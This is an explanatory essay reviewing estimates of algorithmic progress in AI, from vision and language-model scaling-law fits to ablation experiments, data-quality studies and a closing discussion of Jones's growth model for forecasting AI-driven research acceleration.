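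Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the total improvement came from algorithms, compute and data. As with linear programming, the split can depend on the order of the upgrades. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to average each factor's contribution over all six possible orders. Algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the gain in accuracy, depending on the pair of models. Their share was highest between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a design from 2016, and lowest between ResNeXt-101 and a much larger successor. Averaging gives a single answer, but each factor's contribution still depends on the order because the factors interact.

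### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 models tested on text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. They measured performance by loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

Earlier experiments had shown that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. With N for the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D for the number of words or word fragments it learns from, the pattern is:

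loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset. The other two terms are the errors due to the limited size of each. Ho and colleagues mostly set E to zero, because their data could not determine it, and added progress by letting N and D count for more every year. With t for the years since a reference date:

loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

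If g is 0.5, for instance, a model trained one year later performs as if it had e^0.5, or 1.65, times as many parameters. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. According to the fit, required compute halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

The formula counts any reduction in loss over the years as algorithmic progress if the sizes of models and datasets don't explain it. This includes gains from new designs and better training methods, but also from cleaner training text and perhaps from more favourable ways of running the tests. Grace's estimate for chess worked the same way.

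The best-known number from the study is much less certain than the halving time. Ho and colleagues used a pooled estimate from several versions of the formula to calculate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, and called the extrapolation naive. A halving every 8.4 months for nine years gives a factor of 7,400. Over the same period, the ends of the halving time's confidence interval give factors of 190 and 17 million.

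The 22,000-fold gain comes from a formula rather than a direct comparison of models. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data that differed by even 10,000-fold in the compute needed for the same loss, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with as much compute as developers used in 2023. The figure therefore depends on the formula holding far outside the comparisons that the data allow. The formula assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, which Ho and colleagues themselves doubted.

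They estimated that physical compute had grown about a million-fold since 2014. Multiplying this by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for somewhat under two-thirds of the doublings. Its share is larger in their Shapley analysis, at 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

They also estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain by adding a term for models that use it, and got 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of average progress, but is much less than the 61 that Hernandez and Brown found for translation. The two figures are for different tasks and are based on comparisons with different predecessors. The 2014 translation system lacked several years of other improvements, so the figure of 61 includes their effect too.

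### From loss to benchmarks

A model that predicts Wikipedia slightly better isn't necessarily better at programming. Exam-like benchmarks are closer to what users want, but most models soon score near 100% on them, so they can't be used to compare models over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that the gap between them determines the score. Models that took different tests can then be compared on one scale, much as chess players can have comparable Elo ratings without having played each other.

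They related capability to training compute F by

C = k × log(F) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and they had three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so required compute fell each year by a factor of

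e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

With compute held constant, better algorithms would thus have added about 0.3 units of capability a year. The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year in total.

The estimate depends on k, a measure of how strongly capability rises with compute, which comes from just twelve models. With k from LLaMA 2 the yearly factor is 4, and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20. Statistical error widens the range to about 1 to 50. A small k means that extra compute helped little, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The estimate also rises from 6 to 9 if it is based on the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, since some developers reach the top mainly by spending more on compute.

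### The cost of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using a trained model (inference) instead of the cost of training it. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall could come from companies cutting their profit margins, so they repeated the calculation for open models, which anyone may download and run. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic progress lowered the price by a factor of about 3 a year.

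Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. Users who always wanted the best model therefore paid more, even though the cost of doing a fixed task fell.

Threefold a year is close to the rate for language-model training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both figures with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and notes that the three independent sources nearly agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers can improve training or inference efficiency by making the other worse. A developer can train a small model for longer than would normally be worthwhile so that it needs less compute to run, which improves measured inference efficiency but reduces measured training efficiency. *Efficiency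 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

### Sixtyfold a year, and the dispute about it

The highest recent estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after some model has first reached it. This rate affects how soon less wealthy developers can build what only the leaders can build today. It differs from the rate at which better algorithms improve the leaders' own models, partly because latecomers can train on the output of those models.

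Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, such as 40 points, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes showed the compute needed falling 57-fold each year, which he rounded to 60. The median slope showed a 16-fold fall.

One reader objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both had a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the claim but still thought it telling that removing one or two models changed the average this much.

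The individual slopes support his doubts about the method. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year for models with at least 40 points, 30,000-fold for at least 45 and twofold for at least 50. Without the 45-point level, Scher's weighted average would be about 25 instead of 57. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The two companies already had different methods and budgets, so the gap between their models doesn't show how much algorithms improved in that month.

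The median is much less sensitive to such cases, and a comparison within one company gives some support to the faster rates. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasoned at length before answering, so it used extra compute on each question, which offset part of the saving in training.

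Scher and his critic disagreed less about future progress. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of 20 in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted a factor of about 13.

Epoch AI's article is by a co-author of the 2024 language-model study, and includes his own guess for all training compute. Here is how the estimates compare:

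| Source | What falls each year | Yearly factor | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute for a given loss on text | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given benchmark capability | 6 | 1–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models at a given score, without hardware gains | 3 | 1.5–6.8 |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute at a given benchmark level | 16 or 57 | 2–200 |
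| Epoch AI | Training compute, including later training stages | 10 | 2–50 |

The range in the first row is wider than the original because it uses updated data. The ranges in the last two rows are the authors' personal judgements, and Scher's includes an overall guess of 20. Factors of 3 and 10 are both compatible with every row except the third, which isn't about training and where 10 is too high.

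### Anthropic's account of its own models

All the estimates for recent models rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute, because most companies keep it secret. Anthropic released some information about its training compute in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of all earlier models, and considers public estimates of their compute typically too high.

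According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the limit includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post points out that the word "most" still allows for the company's strongest models having used more.

If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress. Suppose they found that required compute fell by a factor of 36 in two years, or sixfold a year. If the newer model used only a third of the compute they assumed, the true factor is 108, or more than tenfold a year. The errors would cancel out if they had overestimated the compute of older models by the same factor.

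Kaplan's view seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which compute contributed 60–95% of the improvement. But that study covered only the period up to 2023 and measured only how well models predict text. Since then, companies have put much more work into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan's article includes a curve of Anthropic's loss over time, following a similar publication by OpenAI, and he notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A fit to loss alone would therefore miss some of the progress he describes. Unlike outside researchers, Anthropic knows how much compute it has used, but it also has a commercial interest in appearing efficient.

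### When better algorithms and larger compute go together

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula for language models assumes everyone has equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality, some laboratories are ahead, and they choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. Better compute figures alone would not correct this problem.

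An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that capability rises by one point whenever effective compute grows tenfold. Two laboratories both increase their compute tenfold in a year, and both improve their algorithms tenfold, so each gains two points. One of them always uses ten times as much compute as the other, and one always has algorithms that are three times as good:

| Laboratory with better algorithms | Apparent gain from tenfold compute | Points left for algorithms | Estimated yearly factor | True factor |
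| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one with more compute | 1.48 points | 0.52 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Neither | 1 point | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The one with less compute | 0.52 points | 1.48 | 670 | 10 |

In the first row, the larger laboratory is ahead for two reasons, but the formula accounts only for its compute. It therefore attributes too much of the yearly gain to compute and too little to algorithms. In the last row, extra compute appears to have little effect, so the formula attributes the gain to algorithms. The formula fits the data perfectly in all three cases, so a good fit does not show that it has divided the gain correctly.

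Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and years from the 2024 study. For simplicity, he considered only how efficiently models use data, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories differ.

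It is unclear whether the real correlation is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better algorithms can stay ahead with less data or compute than its rivals. McCandlish's remarks fit the second possibility. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, he says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it also uses less compute than they do, including its models in such a fit would tend to overstate progress. Overestimating Anthropic's compute has the opposite effect.

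Whitfill also found a hint in the published values of the exponent β that the 2024 study's rate of progress is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37. The study's estimate was about 0.04, which would mean that extra data helps far less than it does in experiments. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, the study may have overstated the rate about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would reduce 2.7-fold a year to roughly 12% a year, well below the usual pace of hardware progress. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. In Epoch AI's article, the co-author of the study accepts that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal",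 but still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely. One of his reasons is that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same training compute, which he converts to a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

The objection applies to almost any estimate that relies on models companies chose to build. To address it, Whitfill prefers experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Such experiments are affordable mainly at small scale, where *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about 7.9-fold from all the innovations it tested.

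## Testing where the gains in language models came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson of the 113-problem survey, and five others, reports the kind of experiment that Whitfill prefers. To account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models, the team rebuilt older methods and trained models with them on the same text as a modern one.

The most important comparison is between the transformer and the network it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A transformer compares every word in a passage directly with the words before it, while an LSTM processes one word at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier ones.

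### Removing one component at a time

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. Gundlach's team started with a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component for an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose this loss because it was the lowest that every version could reach.

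| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | The original formula | 1.09 |
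| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they gained less than the product of their separate gains. The team tested this by building a "retro" transformer with four components reverted at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

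The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse than in the original Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. Likewise, replacing one component of a modern transformer hurts performance more than lacking that component did in an older design, whose parts suited each other. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

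The strength of this interaction depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the four newer components gave a 2.7-fold gain, fairly close to the predicted 3.55, while the full change from the LSTM gave a 5.9-fold gain, even further short of 21.7.

Some innovations are hard to test in tiny models, so the team took estimates of their gains from other papers. These were twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of the network for each word; 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces; and threefold for better data. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, they give a 76-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

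### Gains that grow with compute

A gain measured in a tiny model may be larger in a big one. To test this, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of network. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. At an excess loss of 3.4, equivalent to the total loss of 5.3 used in the ablations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At an excess loss of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much, which makes the transformer a scale-dependent improvement.

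The other changes had almost no effect on how fast transformers improved with compute. The rate was nearly the same for retro and modern transformers, and for transformers trained with AdamW and with ordinary gradient descent.

The team found a second scale-dependent improvement by calculation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models rather than on more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these sizes:

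| Rule | Parameters | Word fragments to train on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| 2022 | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

By the same formulas, switching to the newer rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². It is unclear how many developers followed the older rule, and those who didn't may have gained less.

Gundlach's team then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they use as the compute level of 2023:

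| Source | Gain | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to the 2022 rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so they are shares of doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is nearly 12 doublings, and more than ten of those come from the two scale-dependent changes. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach's team suggests that data, many small innovations or errors in its own curves could account for the rest.

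### Why there is no single speedup factor

The fitted curves have the form

excess loss = A / Cᵃ

where C is training compute. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a chosen loss:

C = (A / excess loss)^(1/a)

For the modern transformer, A is 86.2 and a is 0.093. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and a is 0.067. Because the transformer has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster as compute increases:

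| Excess loss | Transformer needs | LSTM needs | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 210 |
| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²³ | 1,100 |

The first two gains differ slightly from the team's 7.9 and 29 because the published exponents are rounded. Every row compares the same two algorithms, so the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM can only be stated for a particular loss or compute budget. If the curves continued to lower compute, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, and below that the LSTM would be more efficient.

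The choice of baseline also affects yearly rates. Suppose a developer uses the same transformer every year but trains it with 4.1 times as much compute each time, the growth rate the team assumes for notable models. If the first model uses 10¹⁸ operations, an LSTM would need about 90 times as much compute to match it. Five years later, an LSTM would need 1,400 times the newest model's compute to match it. Algorithms therefore seem to have improved by about 70% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first transformer. The second description is more natural because the developer didn't invent anything.

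The team's own calculation uses mixture-of-experts transformers. The gain from these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

A reader of Steven Byrnes's article *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that the 2024 study would mistake growing compute for better algorithms. The study's data include many transformers trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute, so if later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have found no progress in those years. This argument is right in principle, but the reader also noted that the models with more compute were mostly the later ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms.

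The gains from classical algorithms depend on input size in much the same way. For example, the advantage of the best methods for nearest-neighbour search grows with the number of stored items. Step counts for classical algorithms come from mathematical analysis and hold for every n, whereas the exponents 0.093 and 0.067 come from experiments and may not stay the same in larger models. Developers also choose how much compute to use, while the size of a sorting problem is fixed by the list. Two developers with different budgets can therefore see different rates of progress over the same years. At 10¹⁶ operations, the team estimates that better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, less than the 32-fold gain over ten years from hardware that doubles in speed every two years.

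### How far the curves reach

The largest models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. In his Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, accepts that scale dependence probably matters a lot, but describes the paper's first version as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to be extended even further. By the team's figures, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ operations to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²², but the largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷, assuming the usual six operations per parameter for each word fragment. Even the 29-fold gain at an excess loss of 2.5 therefore seems to require extending the LSTM curve slightly beyond the data.

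Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such distances. The gap between the two exponents is 0.026. If the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays the same, making the gap 25% larger raises the total gain from 3,360 to 35,860, and making it 25% smaller lowers the gain to 485. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case, so that conclusion is much more robust than the total.

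The total has also changed between versions of the paper. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which summarises the first version, attributes 91% of the gains at 2 × 10²³ operations to the two changes. Ho quotes a total of over 20,000 at about that number of operations.

Tuning is another source of error. The team got a loss of 6.5 with an established LSTM recipe that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and 5.9 without this step. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same reduction would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which matches the modern transformer's entire measured advantage at that scale. The step helps when a network sees the same small dataset many times, as was common when LSTMs were in use, so the team was probably right to drop it. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time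 on LSTMs, so an undiscovered LSTM setting could narrow the gap.

A redesigned LSTM can outperform the transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with one such redesign, xLSTM, in 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At every compute budget up to 8.5 × 10²² operations, xLSTM reached a lower loss. Several of the researchers work for the company that develops xLSTM, and most of their tests used passages of 8,192 word fragments, a length at which the transformer's many comparisons take a lot of computation. Gundlach's team used passages of only 128 fragments. Still, with xLSTM as the reference, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain would be less than one. The 352-fold gain is an advantage over one old design, and doesn't prove that networks which read word by word must scale badly.

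Other evidence fits the team's estimate at moderate scale. The team extrapolates a 77-fold gain for the transformer at 2017 compute levels. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use published translation results to estimate the gain at 20- to 50-fold. For example, they compare a large transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to a competitor of similar quality that took 1.2 × 10²¹, but that competitor was several networks working together, none of them LSTMs. In their own small experiments, the improvements that help at any scale gave at most a 3.5-fold gain combined. The improvements they expected to need scale worsened the smallest models and made little difference to larger ones.

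Counting operations also leaves out one of the transformer's main advantages. An LSTM has to process the words of a training passage one at a time, while a transformer can process them all at once, which makes fuller use of modern chips. The transformer therefore probably reduced training time by more than it reduced the number of operations.

The team may have underestimated scale dependence elsewhere, because they treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Using the sevenfold gain would raise the total for 2023 to about 11,800, with scale-dependent changes accounting for 97% of it. But the studies disagree widely, and some of the better recipes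 came after the period the team covers.

### Components the experiments left out

Another objection is that the team tested only a handful of components. A commenter on Byrnes's article listed more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that the experiments don't cover, including Muon, a training method the commenter credits with a twofold gain. One of the paper's authors replied that these came after mid-2023, when both their study and the one they were trying to explain end. That answers the objection for the period studied, but it means the 88% share doesn't describe progress since then.

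The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, offers a check on components the team may have missed. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on fixed text as fast as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Gains were similar for a version with 350 million parameters, more than ten times the size of the models in the original experiments, which supports the finding that most innovations don't depend on scale.

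The experiments and the speedrun data agree less well on the size of the gain. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun data a 6.8-fold gain. Gundlach thinks some speedrun tricks work only for that task, but also that his team probably missed some innovations.

Evidence from the largest models is purely observational. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the improvement between Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a knowledge benchmark into contributions from compute, shared methods and each company's own methods. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. For small models that reach a fixed, modest score, shared and company-specific methods matter about equally. This is consistent with better methods helping mainly through scale, but Whitfill's objection applies to this calculation too. Ho and colleagues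 couldn't use their combined benchmarks to test whether the benefit of better methods depends on scale, because too few of their starting models differed enough in compute.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach's team trained all its models on the same collection of web text, so its experiments can't measure what better text contributes. Ho thinks better text contributes a great deal. He points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his article, though training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Models can also learn from other models' output. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

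Byrnes likewise gives data a large role. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 come to a factor of about ten at most. As a check, he uses nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this split:

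| Source | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Programs that use the chips more fully | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but only the first is supported by an independent estimate. Byrnes chose the others to show that his account could fit the total, and he writes that he is not an expert.

Patel and Han (2026) addressed this dispute with an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At the largest budget, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times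 as large, but counted in doublings, as in the table for 2023, it is about twice as large.

The two gains don't seem to multiply here either. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They conclude that data and model improvements are mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, additive effects on scores don't guarantee that the gains in compute multiply.

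Patel and Han's result is compatible with the finding about transformers because their series starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The series therefore excludes the largest change in Gundlach's account. The two studies also use different measures. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than models trained on an older set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

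The advantage of carefully selected text may also shrink as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million word fragments from the web and on five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters however long it trained, but for models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. The researchers expect, by extrapolation, that a full web collection of 240 trillion word fragments will work best unfiltered once training uses about 10³⁰ operations, more than 10,000 times as many as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

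Even well below that level, the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. For one web collection, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the best percentage of text to keep as 0.006 × C^0.14, where C is the number of training operations. That is about 3% at 10¹⁹ operations and 10% at 10²³. For a second collection, the best share at 10²³ operations is 30%. Patel and Han therefore warn that the gains from data in their small models may not carry over to large ones. They add that many model improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

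Gundlach separates the quality of text from the way developers use it. GPT-2's developers trained it on a small collection many times, while later developers trained similar models on a larger one in a single pass. He thinks better text alone gave a two- to fourfold gain over that period, and that the total gain from data was around tenfold or more at some scales because developers also learned how much text to use and how often to repeat it.

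Whether such gains count as algorithmic progress depends on how one defines the term. A program that selects web pages is an algorithm, but the pages aren't, and neither are answers that a company pays experts to write. Text that one model writes to train another is harder to classify. A reader of Byrnes's article gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games it played against itself, so all its training data came from the algorithm.

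## From past rates to forecasts about AI

In the early 2010s, writers on machine intelligence began to cite past speedups as evidence that AI software could improve very quickly. One draft from those years used chess as an example. Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level in 1997, and Deep Junior needed 0.15 trillion to do the same in 2003. The writer called this a 100-fold improvement, or 115% a year, but the two speeds differ by a factor of ten, which is 47% a year.

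After the example, the writer left a reminder to add that such improvements are "not uncommon, with citations". A reader replied with PCAST's 43-million-fold speedup in linear programming, which an earlier paper had also used. An example chosen for its size couldn't show whether large improvements were common.

### Why algorithms and hardware seemed to keep pace

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, asked why algorithms and hardware seemed to improve at similar rates. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, or 41% a year, and few other useful things had improved nearly as fast. Yet the growth rates of algorithms appeared to be within a factor of two of that. The examples he quoted included these:

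| Problem | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000 (58% a year) | 43,000 (104% a year) |
| Large systems of linear equations | 25 years | 10,000 (45% a year) | 1 million (74% a year) |
| Motion of many bodies that attract each other | 30 years | 10 million (71% a year) | 10 billion (115% a year) |

Large companies with huge research budgets make chips, while many small groups that copy one another make algorithms, so Hanson looked for a common cause of progress in both. One possibility was that digital technologies improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but Hanson thought many had improved much more slowly. Better programming tools could have helped both fields, though people in those fields rarely gave the tools much credit. One reader did credit modern languages and compilers. Better algorithms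 might also have made better chips possible, but Hanson had not heard chip progress explained that way.

He preferred the opposite explanation, that hardware drives algorithms. In his view, researchers always have plenty of ideas, and faster computers let them try more. He later added another version, in which people already know of better algorithms but can't use them until computers are big enough to make up for the algorithms' overhead.

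Single processors had almost stopped getting faster, while computers kept gaining processors. If Hanson is right that hardware sets the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms that run on many processors at once should keep improving as before, while those that perform one step at a time should improve more slowly. Self-improving software would also be less likely to make huge gains, because its progress would still depend on better hardware.

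Later surveys of textbook problems fit this prediction only loosely. Tontici found more improvements to parallel algorithms than to sequential ones, but this was already true in the 1980s, about two decades before single-processor speeds stalled. Improvements to sequential algorithms did become rarer, but that may be because many of those algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, according to Liu's lower bounds.

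The coincidence may also result from the choice of examples. Progress varied so much between the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey that they have no common rate to attribute to hardware. Language models fit Hanson's second version better, because the transformer's advantage over older networks seems to grow with training compute.

### When software that improves itself speeds up

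A rate of progress alone doesn't say what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. That also depends on how much research effort the progress required. Forecasters usually relate the two with a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much a program achieves with a fixed amount of computing. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. Doubling the research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as people use up the easy ideas. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

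Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, each improvement takes longer than the last, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research and written r, therefore has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Here is what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

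| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No program can become infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop working before then, but we can't use it to predict when.

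There is a quick way to estimate r from historical data. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the two terms on the right of Jones's formula must cancel out, which gives:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

In the United States from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. An economy like that needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

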